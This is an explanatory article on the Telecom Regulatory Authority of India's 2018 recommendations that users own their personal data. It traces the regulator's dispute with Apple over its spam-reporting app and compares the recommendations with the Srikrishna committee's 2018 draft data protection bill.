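# R. S. Sharma and TRAI's 2018 recommendations on data privacy and user ownership

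## Why did India's telecom regulator take up the ownership of data?

In July 2018 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates the country's phone and internet operators, advised the government that people own their personal data and that the companies holding it are "mere custodians". The advice appeared in *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (2018), a set of recommendations that also covered consent forms and encryption, among other matters. TRAI's chairman, R. S. Sharma, had argued publicly for user ownership over the previous year, mostly against Apple. India had no general data protection law, but a committee of experts under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, was drafting one. Eleven days after TRAI's advice, the committee submitted a bill that gave individuals rights over their data without making them its owners.

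### Sharma and TRAI's powers

Sharma is a career civil servant. Firstpost identified him as the first director general of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity programme. He chaired TRAI from August 2015 to September 2020, according to IIT Kanpur's *Short CV of Dr. RS Sharma*. His term was due to end on 10 August 2018, less than four weeks after the ownership recommendations came out. Business Standard (2018) reported that on 9 August the government extended it to 30 September 2020, the day he would turn 65.

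TRAI can make binding regulations for telecom operators, on spam for instance, but on wider policy it can only advise. Section 11 of the TRAI Act, 1997 governs that advice, which goes to the Department of Telecommunications (DoT). DoT licenses operators, and it approves and implements TRAI's recommendations, sometimes after asking for clarifications or changes (Conventus Law, 2018). DoT usually starts the process by asking TRAI a question. It had not asked for these recommendations, but the Act allows TRAI to make them anyway. TRAI's secretary, Gupta (2018), told DoT in his covering letter that TRAI had opened the consultation "suo-moto", on its own initiative, because so much personal data flows through telecom networks.

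### The law before 2018

In 2017, the law protecting a phone user's data depended on who held it. For companies in general, the main statute was the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act). Under Section 43A, a company that was negligent in securing "sensitive personal data" had to compensate anyone who suffered a wrongful loss. Section 72A made it an offence to knowingly disclose personal information without consent or in breach of the contract under which the company had obtained it.

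Rules issued in 2011 defined personal information as anything that could identify a person, directly or in combination with other information. They defined sensitive data as a subset of this, made up of passwords, financial details, health, sexual orientation, biometrics and a few related items. Most of the duties applied only to sensitive data. Sinha, Hickok and Tiwari (2017), in *Response Submission on TRAI's Consultation Paper*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, noted that the rules on collection, disclosure and transfer did not cover ordinary personal information, and that the regime did not cover government bodies at all. Ranganathan, in *Dialing for data protection*, written for the Internet Democracy Project, pointed out that a user could withdraw consent, but the company could then refuse to provide the service.

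Telecom operators had more rules to follow. The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 barred their staff from intercepting or divulging messages except as the law required. Their licences required them to protect the privacy of communications, and let them use or disclose a customer's information only as far as the service required, unless the customer had consented in writing or the information was already public. The licences also required operators to support state surveillance by installing monitoring equipment, keeping call and internet records for at least a year, and refraining from bulk encryption. Ranganathan observed that such long retention periods defeat the principle of collecting as little data as possible.

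Call logs are not on the 2011 list of sensitive data. An operator's licence protected the logs it held, but the law gave much less protection to logs held by a phone maker or an app on the handset. TRAI's dispute with Apple was over data on the handset.

### The Apple dispute

TRAI launched an app called Do Not Disturb (DND) in June 2016. It let people add their number to India's national register of phone numbers whose owners do not want marketing calls, and report anyone who called or texted them anyway. Google carried the app in its Android store.

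The app needed access to a lot of data on the user's phone to work as TRAI intended. In a table of permissions published after it relaunched its apps in June 2017, TRAI explained that DND 2.0 read contacts to identify people who were probably not telemarketers, text messages to detect spam automatically, and the call log to find the offending number. TRAI added that a message went to the operator only when the user chose to report it, and that TRAI had published the previous version's source code.

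Apple did not let third-party apps read calls and messages. BloombergQuint gave the example of Truecaller, a caller-identification app. On Android it showed an unknown caller's name on the screen, while an iPhone user had to copy the number and look it up by hand. TRAI and Apple talked for about a year without agreeing.

In early August 2017, Sharma accused Apple of "data colonisation" for denying customers the right to share their data with the regulator. He made the accusation in an interview with *The Times of India*, reported in Scroll.in's *Apple is anti-consumer, indulging in data colonisation, says Trai*, and said, "My call logs or my SMS data cannot be the data of the device ..." He told BloombergQuint that the question was who owns the data, and whether any platform may curtail the owner's right to share it. The Quint quoted him saying that no company could be "the guardian of a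 user's data".

In an interview carried by Business Standard, Sharma asked people not to confuse data ownership with privacy. He said the issue was the user's ownership of data and the ability to share it consciously "with the regulator and third party". The argument for ownership therefore began as an argument for getting data out of a phone. The idea that ownership also limits what companies may do with data they hold became prominent in TRAI's later documents.

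Nandan Nilekani, the influential former chairman of UIDAI, supported Sharma, saying that companies operating in India should have to give data back to the users who contributed it. The Week reported his remark alongside criticism from Anand Parthasarathy, a technology editor, who called the colonisation charge "bizarre and over-the-top". Parthasarathy thought Apple deserved applause for its strictness in a country with a cavalier attitude to data privacy.

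Apple at first said little in public beyond pointing to its privacy policy. It made its fullest argument in 2018, in a confidential filing on TRAI's draft spam regulations. The news site MediaNama obtained the filing through a right-to-information request, and Communications Today's *Apple Opposes Access to Phone Logs for TRAI's Spam Reporting App* reprinted it. Because TRAI does not license Apple, the draft would have made operators ensure that every phone on their networks granted the permissions a TRAI-approved app required. Operators might have had to cut off phones that did not.

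Apple replied that its system already let an app register a user's preferences and send a complaint about a message the user had selected. The system blocked apps from automatically sending personal information and usage history to a third party "without the user directing that action". Apple said it could not allow this only for selected apps or recipients, so allowing it would expose users to tracking they had not invited and might not notice. It cited the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment in support.

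Sharma and Apple were closer than the rhetoric suggests. Both accepted that a user may send a spam message to the authorities, but they disagreed about what counts as the user's decision. Sharma held that granting the app its permissions was an owner's choice, which Apple had no standing to overrule. Apple held that users had to decide on each disclosure, because people grant permissions without grasping what follows. TRAI gave much the same warning about other people's apps in its consultation paper that August, saying that users often grant access without fully understanding the implications. That rather weakens the idea that ownership alone could settle the argument.

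TRAI kept the threat in its final spam regulation, which it released three days after the ownership recommendations. TelecomTalk quoted the terms, which gave operators six months to ensure that smartphones supported the app's permissions. After that, TRAI could order operators to "de-recognise" devices that did not.

It never came to that. Apple had by then announced a reporting feature for iOS 12, its 2018 operating system. The user turns on an extension in the settings, then swipes on a recent call, or presses a button in a message thread, and selects "Report". TRAI built its app on this feature, and The Next Web's *Indian telecom regulator's DND app finally lands on the App Store* (2018) reported that it was available for iPhones by 30 November. Apple still did not give TRAI access to the logs. Gadgets 360 found no sign that the app had special privileges, and TRAI itself described the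 iPhone version as having "limited features". Entrackr judged that the regulator's pressure had worked "to some extent". That seems fair, though any developer could use the feature and Apple may have had other reasons to build it.

### The consultation paper and the privacy judgment

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up the Srikrishna committee on 31 July 2017. On 9 August, TRAI published its consultation paper, *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (2017), which had the same title as the later recommendations. MLex's *India's Trai to examine privacy issues, data security relating to telecom networks* (2017) relayed a report in *The Economic Times* that TRAI's irritation with Apple had prompted the consultation, and that some observers already doubted TRAI's jurisdiction.

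The paper itself offers some support for the Apple theory. TRAI complained about device makers that restrict third parties' access to data on a phone "even with the consent of the user" while using the same data for their own purposes. The passage named no company, but the target was fairly clear. The Apple dispute accounts for only a small part of the document, however. TRAI wrote that it was "ambiguous" who owned subscribers' data and who had authority to use, trade or delete it, and it wanted the question settled partly for economic reasons. It argued that if data belongs to users, they can use it "to better their own lives".

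TRAI gave three grounds for government intervention. Consumers know less than companies do about how much data companies collect and what it is worth. They underestimate the long-term consequences of agreeing to share it. And a service provider that holds data nobody else has can use it to move into neighbouring markets and extend its monopoly. To address the monopoly problem, TRAI proposed data portability, which would let users extract all their data from one service and share it with another, so that newer firms could compete. TRAI also said that an existing consent framework, a government technical standard for recording a user's permission to share data electronically, was suitable for monitoring how companies use data. These recommendations applied Sharma's argument against Apple more broadly. The dispute with Apple probably explains their timing and some of their vocabulary, but TRAI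 seems likely to have wanted the wider programme anyway.

The paper closed with twelve questions. One was how to help users "own and take control" of their data, though TRAI did not define ownership. Others included whether a company's rights could ever override an individual's, whether internet services should face the same rules as operators, and what exceptions the state should have for surveillance.

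Two weeks later, on 24 August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the constitution protects privacy as part of the right to life and personal liberty. The court based the right on dignity and autonomy, included control over personal information in it, and recognised that private companies as well as the state can threaten it. The state may still restrict privacy, but only with a law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. The court also called on the government to create a data protection regime. The ruling did not depend on treating data as property. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation (2017), a digital rights group, TRAI and UIDAI were the only two statutory bodies that had argued in the case against a fundamental right to privacy.

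### What the respondents wanted

TRAI extended its deadline for comments twice, to 6 November 2017, so most respondents wrote after the judgment. TRAI later reported that most of them thought personal data should belong to the individual it describes. It gave no numbers, and the agreement was fairly superficial.

Operators mainly wanted their competitors regulated. Gadgets 360's *Airtel, Idea, Others Tell TRAI to Apply Same Data Protection Rules* set out their case, which the industry summed up as "same service same rules". Airtel and Idea considered the privacy terms in their own licences sufficient, but objected that internet calling and messaging services, device makers and browsers handled the same data without those terms. Airtel said it could not send customers' personal data abroad, while other players could. Some respondents also complained that operators had to hand over call records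 and locations to law enforcement, while internet services had no matching duty.

Software companies and app providers answered that the businesses were not comparable. Operators own their infrastructure, hold rights to spectrum and have assured revenue, whereas internet services often charge users nothing and must earn money in other ways. They added that the IT Act already applied to everyone and that licensing would hamper innovation. iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software product industry, disagreed with them and opposed any lighter regulation of internet services. It also shared TRAI's enthusiasm for "empowering" users, who in its view would be rich in data before they were rich in money. It wanted operators to give subscribers their own call records, bills and browsing history in machine-readable form, ready to share by consent. But it did not treat the user as sole owner, because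 companies could "co-create" data with users and keep a copy.

The civil society groups wanted the strongest rights and were the most sceptical of ownership as the way to get them. Sinha and colleagues answered TRAI's empowerment argument by pointing out that property can be sold, and that people who have little idea how much data companies collect about them will sell on bad terms. Data also differs from land or goods because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. They accepted that users' interests in their data should give rise to specific rights, but warned that treating data as property would raise questions of taxation and require lawmakers to update property legislation. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked TRAI to treat privacy as something "above and beyond" ownership, a set of rights that a person cannot give away. If that is right, people could not sign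 away these rights in a single contract, as an owner can with property.

These groups also doubted that TRAI was the right body for the job. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked it to stay within its statutory powers and improve operators' practices until Parliament passed a general law. Ranganathan favoured tougher licence conditions and said that recommending rules for "all players in the ecosystem" would exceed TRAI's mandate. In its *Comments to Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's Consultation Paper* (2017), the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi questioned whether telecom needed a separate framework at all while the Srikrishna committee was at work. TRAI heard the parties again at an open house in New Delhi on 1 February 2018. It acknowledged the charge of overreach in its summary of the responses, but still addressed its ownership recommendation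 to the whole "digital ecosystem", its phrase for operators, devices, operating systems, browsers, apps and anything else that handles user data.

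## What did TRAI recommend, and what did it leave out?

TRAI's recommendations document of 16 July 2018 covered ten topics. For each, TRAI summarised the responses it had received, added its own analysis, and then either made recommendations or explained why it would not. It made 24 recommendations on four of the topics: the definition and ownership of personal data, the adequacy of existing law, "user empowerment", and security. It explicitly made none on the other six.

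TRAI recommended a right to have data deleted, which a user would have to exercise. Sathe (2018) wrote in the Huffington Post article *After Securing Net Neutrality In India, TRAI Goes To Bat* that TRAI wanted companies to stop storing people's data once they left a service, except where the law required it. Sathe cited paragraph 2.46, but there TRAI was reporting what respondents wanted.

### What the user owns

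TRAI declared in paragraph 2.20(b) that users own the personal data that companies in the digital ecosystem collect or store about them, and that those companies have no "primary rights" over it. It kept the broad 2011 definition of personal information, so the claim covers more than the short list of sensitive items.

TRAI separated ownership from control. In paragraph 2.12 it defined ownership as "a proprietary right in a thing or claim", and control as the competence to take decisions about data. An operator that decides how long to store a subscriber's browsing history, and what to look for in it, controls the history without owning it. A company that controls data must obtain explicit consent, use the data only for the purposes it has named, and answer for any failure to comply.

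TRAI also qualified its position on ownership. It wrote in paragraph 2.19 that privacy is not "solely" a property right. It also rejected any complete transfer of a person's rights over their data, because the owner could then no longer use or access the data, which it called untenable.

TRAI's version of ownership is unusual because the owner cannot sell her data outright. She can use it, let a company use it for a stated purpose, end that permission, take the data elsewhere and, within limits, have it deleted. TRAI kept the word "owns", but its position is very close to the Internet Freedom Foundation's view that people cannot give these rights away.

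The limit is easier to defend than TRAI's argument for it. Some respondents had pointed out that people can copy data infinitely, so a person could sell a company a permanent copy, with the right to resell it, and still keep her own. TRAI's objection applies only to a sale that shuts the seller out of her own data. Its consent rules would prevent the sale of a permanent copy, because they tie each use to a purpose and let the user withdraw consent. Those rules would work equally well without calling the user an owner.

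TRAI's claim that companies lack "primary" rights presumably leaves them with secondary ones, but TRAI did not list them. The non-profit IT for Change (ITfC, 2017) had asked for legal definitions of who owns the various kinds of user data, including data derived from it, such as a credit score calculated from phone bills. TRAI's recommendations do not settle who owns such a score.

The recommendations also do not deal with data about two people at once. In its 2017 consultation paper, TRAI had warned that apps collect information about strangers through consenting customers, for example by building a phone directory from users' contacts. A call log raises the same problem because it describes both the caller and the person who answered. Sharma had spoken of "my call logs" in the dispute with Apple, but the other party to each call could make the same claim to the record of that call.

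Later, in paragraph 2.75, TRAI went further and called users' ownership rights "supreme". It added that companies' rights should not "normally" supersede them, but did not specify the exceptions. That discussion ended without recommendations, so these remarks never became part of TRAI's formal advice.

### Consent and the torch app

TRAI took its ideas about consent largely from a 2012 expert group led by A. P. Shah, a retired chief justice of the Delhi High Court. The group said that before collecting personal data, a "data controller" (whoever decides why and how to process the data) should explain in plain language what it wants, why, and whether it will disclose the data to others. The user should then be free to accept or refuse.

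In paragraph 2.59, TRAI recommended that telecom consumers have rights to notice, choice and consent. Services should let users consent to one purpose and refuse another, and data controllers should be barred from using pre-ticked boxes. Terms should follow short, unbiased templates in several languages. Phone makers should disclose their terms before the sale, since many buyers saw them only after paying.

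TRAI's best illustration is a torch app, which uses a phone's camera flash as a light. In paragraph 2.57, TRAI complained that such an app may ask for access to the camera, microphone and contact list, although by TRAI's account the light needs none of them.

TRAI wanted every product designed from the start for "data minimisation", which means collecting only the bare minimum of data that a service needs. Under this rule, the developer of the torch app could not collect a user's contacts, even with her explicit consent. That fits poorly with the idea that users own their data, since a user who would happily trade her contacts for a free torch may not do so. A decent reason to stop her is that the contacts are other people's details too, but TRAI did not give it.

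Suppose the developer adds a feature that switches on the light when the user claps. The app now needs the microphone for a purpose, so it may ask for access. It would have to ask separately, with the consent box unticked and the reason stated briefly in a language the user reads. TRAI also thought a company should not withhold the whole service from someone who doesn't agree to everything. A user who refused microphone access could still turn the torch on with a button. TRAI made this point in paragraph 2.55 of its analysis but left it out of the recommendations.

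TRAI also objected to a "waterfall model", in which a company treats one consent as permission for many other companies, without the user's knowledge. TRAI would have called it a serious breach if the torch developer sent its recordings to an advertising firm on that basis, but none of the 24 recommendations bans the practice by name. TRAI did recommend that agreements contain clauses limiting the purposes of collection. A clause that mentioned only clapping would rule out advertising, so the protection would depend largely on who wrote the clause.

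TRAI argued in paragraph 2.55 that a user's consent should not absolve controllers, or the firms that process data for them, of responsibility for unintended harm. This is probably the most valuable idea in its discussion of consent, because it would prevent companies from treating consent as a waiver. TRAI left it out of its recommendations.

### A consent framework for telecom

A right to withdraw consent is of little use if nobody can find the original permission, so TRAI wanted a consent framework for telecom. It would be based on the government's existing technical standard and the Reserve Bank of India's *Non-Banking Financial Company* (2016), a set of directions for firms called account aggregators.

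An account aggregator carries financial information from one institution to another at the customer's request. If a customer wants a lender to see her bank statements, the aggregator records her consent in a standard form that states what information she is sharing, why, who will receive it and when the permission expires. The aggregator sends this record to her bank, which checks it, digitally signs the statements and sends them back. The aggregator then forwards them to the lender.

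Under the directions, the Reserve Bank of India does not let the aggregator keep the statements or treat them as its property, and the lender may use them only as the consent record allows. The customer can revoke her consent wholly or in part. (TRAI called the aggregator a "data fiduciary", a term the Srikrishna committee would soon apply to data controllers.)

In a telecom version of the Reserve Bank's scheme, the operator would take the bank's place. Kesari (2018), in *The curious TRAI take on privacy*, relayed a suggestion that subscribers might send their billing data, which only operators held, to other companies' apps. Similarly, TRAI liked the Reserve Bank's scheme because people could use their financial history to get services from a competing provider. The framework would give users more control, but its main purpose was to get data shared between companies.

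TRAI said it might work on the details once the government had approved a general privacy framework. India has since added the idea of a registered go-between for consent to its general law. Roy, a privacy lawyer, explains that rules notified on 13 November 2025 set terms for registering these "consent managers".

### Moving, deleting and securing data

TRAI recommended data portability because people get stuck with a device or service that holds their data. It also recommended the right to be forgotten, a rare case where it derived a specific power from ownership. It reasoned in paragraph 2.58 that users should be able to delete their data at their discretion because they own it. It made both rights subject to existing law, so a subscriber could not, for instance, delete call records that her operator had to keep under its licence.

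In *Data Protection*, Pahwa complained that TRAI had confused deletion with the right to be forgotten, which he understood as removal from search engine results. TRAI's usage had some basis in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which TRAI cited. That article uses both names for one right.

TRAI recommended that phone users be able to delete pre-installed apps that are not part of the device's "basic functionality", and to download any "certified" app without interference from the device. The recommendation on downloads clearly recalls the quarrel with Apple. TRAI did not explain which functions are basic or who would certify apps. When TRAI (2018) summarised the recommendations for consumer organisations that August, it left out the exception for basic functions, which implied that users could delete any pre-installed app. TRAI had also argued, in paragraph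 2.56, that phones should not upload stored data automatically unless the user turned that function on, but it did not make this a recommendation.

Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom and when. TRAI wanted to restrain every company in the digital ecosystem from using metadata to identify individual users. Pahwa asked how TRAI expected to do that. According to Sathe, Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society pointed out that telecom licences themselves require operators to collect metadata.

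The licences require operators to analyse data as well as collect it. Under clause 39.22 of the Department of Telecommunications' *Unified Licence Agreement* (2024), operators must search call records for subscribers who call large numbers of people day and night, and give the government a list of suspects. This looks very much like using metadata to identify individual users, and TRAI's rule has no exception for it.

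TRAI was more cautious about anonymised data, meaning data with the identifying details removed. Respondents had cited research showing that analysts can sometimes still identify the people in such data. TRAI recommended a study to set standards for anonymisation.

By TRAI's account, DoT limited operators to 40-bit encryption keys unless they obtained written permission and deposited the decryption keys with the department. The Reserve Bank required at least 128 bits for internet banking. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. TRAI asked DoT to bring its standards into line with other sectors, and asked the government for a national policy on encrypting personal data. It recommended that telecom consumers' data be encrypted in transit and in storage, and that authorised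 bodies be able to decrypt it with the consumer's consent or where the law required it.

Companies would also have to disclose privacy breaches on their websites, along with what they had done about them. TRAI wanted to require every company in the ecosystem to join a common platform for reporting breaches, but it proposed only encouraging and rewarding companies for sharing information. It did not adopt a proposal from respondents that companies tell affected users within 48 hours.

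None of the 24 recommendations sets a penalty, although TRAI had observed that the most a company could have to pay under Section 43A of the IT Act, five crore rupees (50 million), might not deter offenders. Many respondents had asked for an independent data protection authority, but TRAI recommended only that the government create a mechanism for handling telecom consumers' complaints about data. It left open what remedy a user, as the owner of her data, would have if a custodian ignored her.

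### Operators' rules for everyone

TRAI's most ambitious proposal, in paragraph 2.39(b), was to apply telecom operators' privacy rules and licence conditions to the whole digital ecosystem until India had a general data protection law. The government would issue a policy framework for regulating devices, operating systems, browsers and apps.

TRAI reasoned that the phone had become part of the network. Telephones used to be simple instruments, and the exchange kept the records. Now the handset and its software log calls, locations and browsing, but no licence binds the companies that make them. TRAI compared operators to pipes and devices to taps, and wanted safeguards on both because all of a user's data passes through them.

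TRAI did not list the licence conditions it wanted to extend, and the choice matters. The obvious candidate is the limit in clause 37 on what operators may do with customers' information. But clause 37 also bans bulk encryption, and TRAI probably did not want to impose that ban on every messaging app. Earlier in the document, TRAI had named conditions 37 to 40 among the provisions bearing on privacy and data security, and these conditions include the operators' surveillance duties.

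Another difficulty is that in Clause 39.23 the Department of Telecommunications forbids operators to send user information outside India, with narrow exceptions such as foreign subscribers who are roaming. If this term applied to a global email or social media service, the service would have to drastically change where it keeps its data. TRAI presumably had only the protective terms in mind, but one could easily call a ban on exporting data protective.

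The proposal also fits poorly with TRAI's account of its scope. In paragraph 1.10, TRAI wrote that it had considered only operators, the devices people use to reach the network, and the users themselves. Business Standard reported an even narrower limit, to operators alone. Yet eight of the recommendations apply to "all entities" or "all the entities" in the digital ecosystem, and the ownership claim is just as broad. The two are consistent if TRAI was protecting telecom users from whoever held their data. Read that way, however, the limit excludes little, because it covers every service those users use and, by TRAI's figures, 430.3 million of India's 462.1 million internet users were on mobile phones.

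TRAI also seems to contradict itself about existing protection. Paragraph 2.39 calls the framework for telecom consumers insufficient, while paragraph 2.99 describes operators as having a "fairly robust" one. Most of the conflict disappears because TRAI thought the law dealt reasonably well with operators and badly with everybody else. Conventus Law read TRAI's position in much the same way. Some conflict remains, because TRAI also wanted to fix the operators' encryption and give their customers new rights, which suggests that the framework didn't already ensure privacy.

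Conventus Law thought that DoT could apply the measures on encryption, consent, minimal collection and breaches to operators without waiting for Parliament, by amending their licences. The recommendation that made the headlines, users' ownership of their data, may have been among the hardest for DoT to carry out. Kesari doubted that the department could take similar action on ownership of data held by online services, because MeitY was responsible for internet policy.

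### The six topics without recommendations

TRAI's first and strangest omission concerns data controllers. Although it had declared companies custodians, it declined in paragraph 2.76 to recommend what rights and responsibilities controllers should have, saying that these must be similar in every sector of the economy and so belonged with the Srikrishna committee. TRAI had already recommended many duties for controllers under other headings, including the ban on pre-ticked boxes, but it left out the general account, such as a legal definition of controllers and processors and a principle of accountability for misuse. Pahwa found TRAI's explanation unconvincing, since nearly everything in the document was part of the framework the committee was preparing.

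TRAI backed away from the auditing technology it had wanted in its consultation paper, which would have let a regulator monitor how companies use data. Respondents had warned that such a system could become a universal back door into internet services. TRAI acknowledged that automated auditing would mean inspecting every packet of data on the internet, which might invade privacy. It favoured a mix of software and human auditors, and left the matter until a general law was in place.

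TRAI also made no recommendations on encouraging data businesses, or on "data sandboxes", collections of anonymised data on which companies could test new products. Most respondents opposed a government-run sandbox. Some argued that it would breach the constitution's protection of private property, an argument that assumes the data is already somebody's property. TRAI did not respond to this argument, though doing so might have been a good opportunity to say whose property the data is.

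TRAI left cross-border data transfers to the Srikrishna committee, but it did set out the costs and benefits of keeping data in India. It leaned towards letting most data leave the country while storing critical and sensitive data at home. It wanted transfers to go only to countries with adequate privacy protection and a treaty with India on legal assistance. One of its concerns was police access to data. Google had produced at least some data in response to only 55% of the 3,452 requests the Indian government made in the first half of 2016.

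The last omission concerned the state. TRAI agreed with the Supreme Court that any exception to privacy must be necessary and proportionate, and it wrote in paragraph 2.32 that data protection rules should bind government bodies and private companies equally. But it made neither view a recommendation, saying that only a law could create exceptions and that the law was still to come. An Indian phone user's ownership of her call records would therefore hold against her operator, but TRAI gave no advice on when the police could read them.

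## How did the Srikrishna committee's draft differ?

The Srikrishna committee gave MeitY its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, on 27 July 2018, together with the draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018. The draft did not specify who owns personal data. It gave individuals, whom the committee called "data principals", enforceable rights and placed matching duties on "data fiduciaries", the committee's term for data controllers, which could be companies or public bodies.

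A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has to look after another person's interests because that person depends on them. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, the committee saw people as similarly dependent on the companies that provide them with services. It concluded that a company must deal fairly with a person's data and use it only for authorised purposes. Arghya Sengupta, a member of the committee, defended this model in The Wire the following week. He argued that a patient does not own what she tells her doctor, but shares it for a specific purpose and trusts the doctor to keep to it.

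The committee's draft called individuals "data principals" and the organisations that use their data "data fiduciaries". European law calls them "data subjects" and "data controllers". Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told BloombergQuint that the European terms make the controllers sound like masters, and he called the committee's alternative a beautiful construct. TRAI had also wanted to give companies a lower status when it called them "mere custodians".

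### The two texts compared

PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* sets out the bill's main terms, and Firstpost examined individuals' rights clause by clause. The table compares those terms with TRAI's 24 recommendations.

| | TRAI's recommendations | 2018 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal relation | Users own their personal data; companies are custodians without "primary rights" | Individuals have listed rights; companies have duties as fiduciaries |
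| Consent | Separate choices for users; no pre-ticked boxes; a framework for revoking consent | Informed and revocable; explicit for sensitive data; several grounds for processing without consent |
| Portability | A right for telecom consumers, subject to existing law | A right to receive or transfer data in machine-readable form, for automated processing only and possibly for a fee |
| Right to be forgotten | Deletion, subject to existing law | An end to continuing disclosure, if an adjudicating officer agrees |
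| Breach notice | Disclosure on the company's website | Report to the regulator if harm is likely; the regulator decides whether the individual should know |
| Processing by the state | No recommendation | No consent needed for state services and benefits; exemptions for national security and law enforcement |
| Storage in India | No recommendation | A copy of all personal data in India, unless the government exempts it; "critical" data only in India |
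| Penalties | None | Up to 15 crore rupees (150 million) or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; prison for some offences |
| Enforcement body | An unspecified complaints mechanism for telecom consumers | A Data Protection Authority, with appeals to a tribunal and then the Supreme Court |

The largest practical difference is in the last two rows. TRAI had worried that the IT Act's maximum penalty of five crore rupees might not deter anyone. Under the draft, a company with a worldwide turnover of 10,000 crore could face a penalty of 400 crore for a serious breach of its duties. In *Srikrishna report*, a Business Today article, Dubey (2018) still thought the penalties too lenient for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. But the fixed sum of 15 crore matters only for companies with a turnover below 375 crore, since the percentage gives a higher figure for larger ones.

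On consent, the committee took up two ideas that TRAI had endorsed in its analysis but left out of its recommendations. The first was that companies should not withhold a whole service from someone who refuses some of the terms. Under the draft, Sunil Abraham of the Centre for Internet and Society explained in *Data Localisation May Pinch Startups and Payments Firms*, a "take it or leave it" contract could require only data necessary for the service. The second was that consent should not excuse a company from responsibility for harm. The committee proposed treating a privacy policy rather like a product. As NewsClick's *Srikrishna Committee Report* described it, a company whose users did not fully know what they were agreeing to could be liable much as if it had sold them a faulty car.

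The draft was less generous to people who withdrew consent. If a contract needed the data, they would bear "all legal consequences" of withdrawing. Dubey took this to mean that individuals have no right over their data. That seems too strong, because the clause applied only to data necessary for the contract. It might mean, for example, that a subscriber who stopped her operator from using her billing address had to pay for ending her plan early. But companies write the contracts, so Dubey had some reason to expect them to hide unpleasant consequences in the fine print.

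TRAI's right to be forgotten would let people have their data deleted, while the committee's would let them stop a company from disclosing it, for instance because the disclosure had served its purpose or they had withdrawn consent. They would have to apply to an adjudicating officer at the new authority, who would weigh their request against other people's freedom of speech and right to information. Weighing those rights makes sense for a search result about an old conviction, but not for browsing history that nobody else has seen.

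Suppose a subscriber leaves her operator and wants it to erase her browsing history. Under TRAI's recommendations she could demand this, unless the operator's licence required it to keep the records. Under the draft she could ask the officer to stop the operator from passing the history to advertisers, but she had no general right to have it erased. The draft would separately require the operator to keep data "only as long as may be reasonably necessary", a phrase quoted in The Hindu's *Drafting a data protection Bill*. Firstpost argued that companies could easily get round this limit by citing continuing purposes such as record-keeping, research or possible legal claims. It also objected that, under the draft's portability provisions, a company could keep a copy of the data it sent to a competitor.

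Neither TRAI's recommendations nor the committee's draft guaranteed that users would learn of a breach of their data. TRAI's rule would have put the notice on a website that users might never visit. Under the draft, the company would judge whether harm was likely, and the authority would then decide whether users should be told. PRS Legislative Research saw a conflict of interest in letting the company make that judgment, because reported breaches would count towards its public trust score. In Business Today's *Data Privacy Defanged*, Atul Gupta of KPMG said that nothing in the draft stopped a company from informing people anyway. The magazine responded that few companies would do so voluntarily.

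The draft bill covered the state as well as companies, as TRAI had favoured. But it let the state process data without consent when providing services, benefits, licences or permits. In its report, the committee defended such an exception for welfare, arguing that someone who needs a benefit is in no position to refuse. The bill's exception was broader. PRS Legislative Research pointed out that it covered all the state's services, including those of public sector telecom companies, while their private competitors would need consent. According to Firstpost, the right to portability did not apply to such processing. A customer of a state-owned operator might therefore have been unable to refuse the processing or take her data elsewhere.

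The committee was also stricter than TRAI on storage. TRAI had leaned towards keeping only critical and sensitive data in India, while the draft required a copy of nearly everything. The Caravan's *Data Localisation and the RTI Act* listed the arguments on each side. Local copies might help the police, hinder foreign intelligence agencies and bring investment in data centres, but they would also raise companies' costs and create barriers to trade. PRS Legislative Research doubted that the police would always benefit, since a company registered abroad might still insist on a request under a legal assistance treaty. The draft did not define "critical" data, but Inc42's *What Will Be The Fate Of TRAI Recommendations And The RBI Circular* (2018) said the government would probably classify telecom data as critical.

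### Sengupta's case against ownership

Sengupta thought ownership was a well-meant idea that would hurt the people it was supposed to help. He began with kinds of personal data, such as a name, an address or a sexual orientation. He asked whether you can sell your address, give away your health information or lease your credit history, and he expected most people to find the questions absurd.

The argument works well for names but less well for credit histories, because sharing bank statements through an account aggregator, for a stated purpose and period, is somewhat like leasing them. The scheme doesn't support TRAI's position much either, though, because it works without anyone deciding who owns the statements.

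Sengupta's most serious argument is that if users owned their personal data, companies would make its sale a condition of service, because owners can sell what they own and companies write the contracts on the internet. A user who accepted would lose all her rights over the data. Even under a less harsh contract, she would have to give up some of her property to use almost any service, and she would keep only the rights the company had chosen to write down. Sinha and colleagues had given TRAI a similar warning in 2017.

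TRAI had listened, at least in part, and rejected any complete transfer of a person's rights over her data, so Sengupta's argument does not refute TRAI's reasoning. But TRAI put this limit in its analysis, and none of its 24 recommendations forbids users to sell their data. If Parliament had enacted the ownership recommendation as it stood, the courts would have had to decide whether an owner could sell. Sengupta's warning was therefore a good reason not to copy the recommendation into law without TRAI's reasoning.

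Sengupta also argued that ownership would strengthen the state. Governments can take private property for a public purpose if they pay compensation. If data were property, he wrote, the state could take data about someone's sexual orientation and use it without following any privacy principles. This would follow only if ownership replaced every other protection. TRAI had not proposed that, and the Supreme Court's 2017 judgment would still have protected privacy whatever Parliament said about property.

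The draft supports Sengupta's argument less than he suggested. He wrote that the fiduciary relationship would let the state use data only as far as a public function required. Yet the draft let the state collect data for its services without consent or the compensation that an owner would get. When the state processed data for national security under a law, or for law enforcement, most of the draft's duties did not apply. The state still had to process the data fairly and reasonably and keep it secure.

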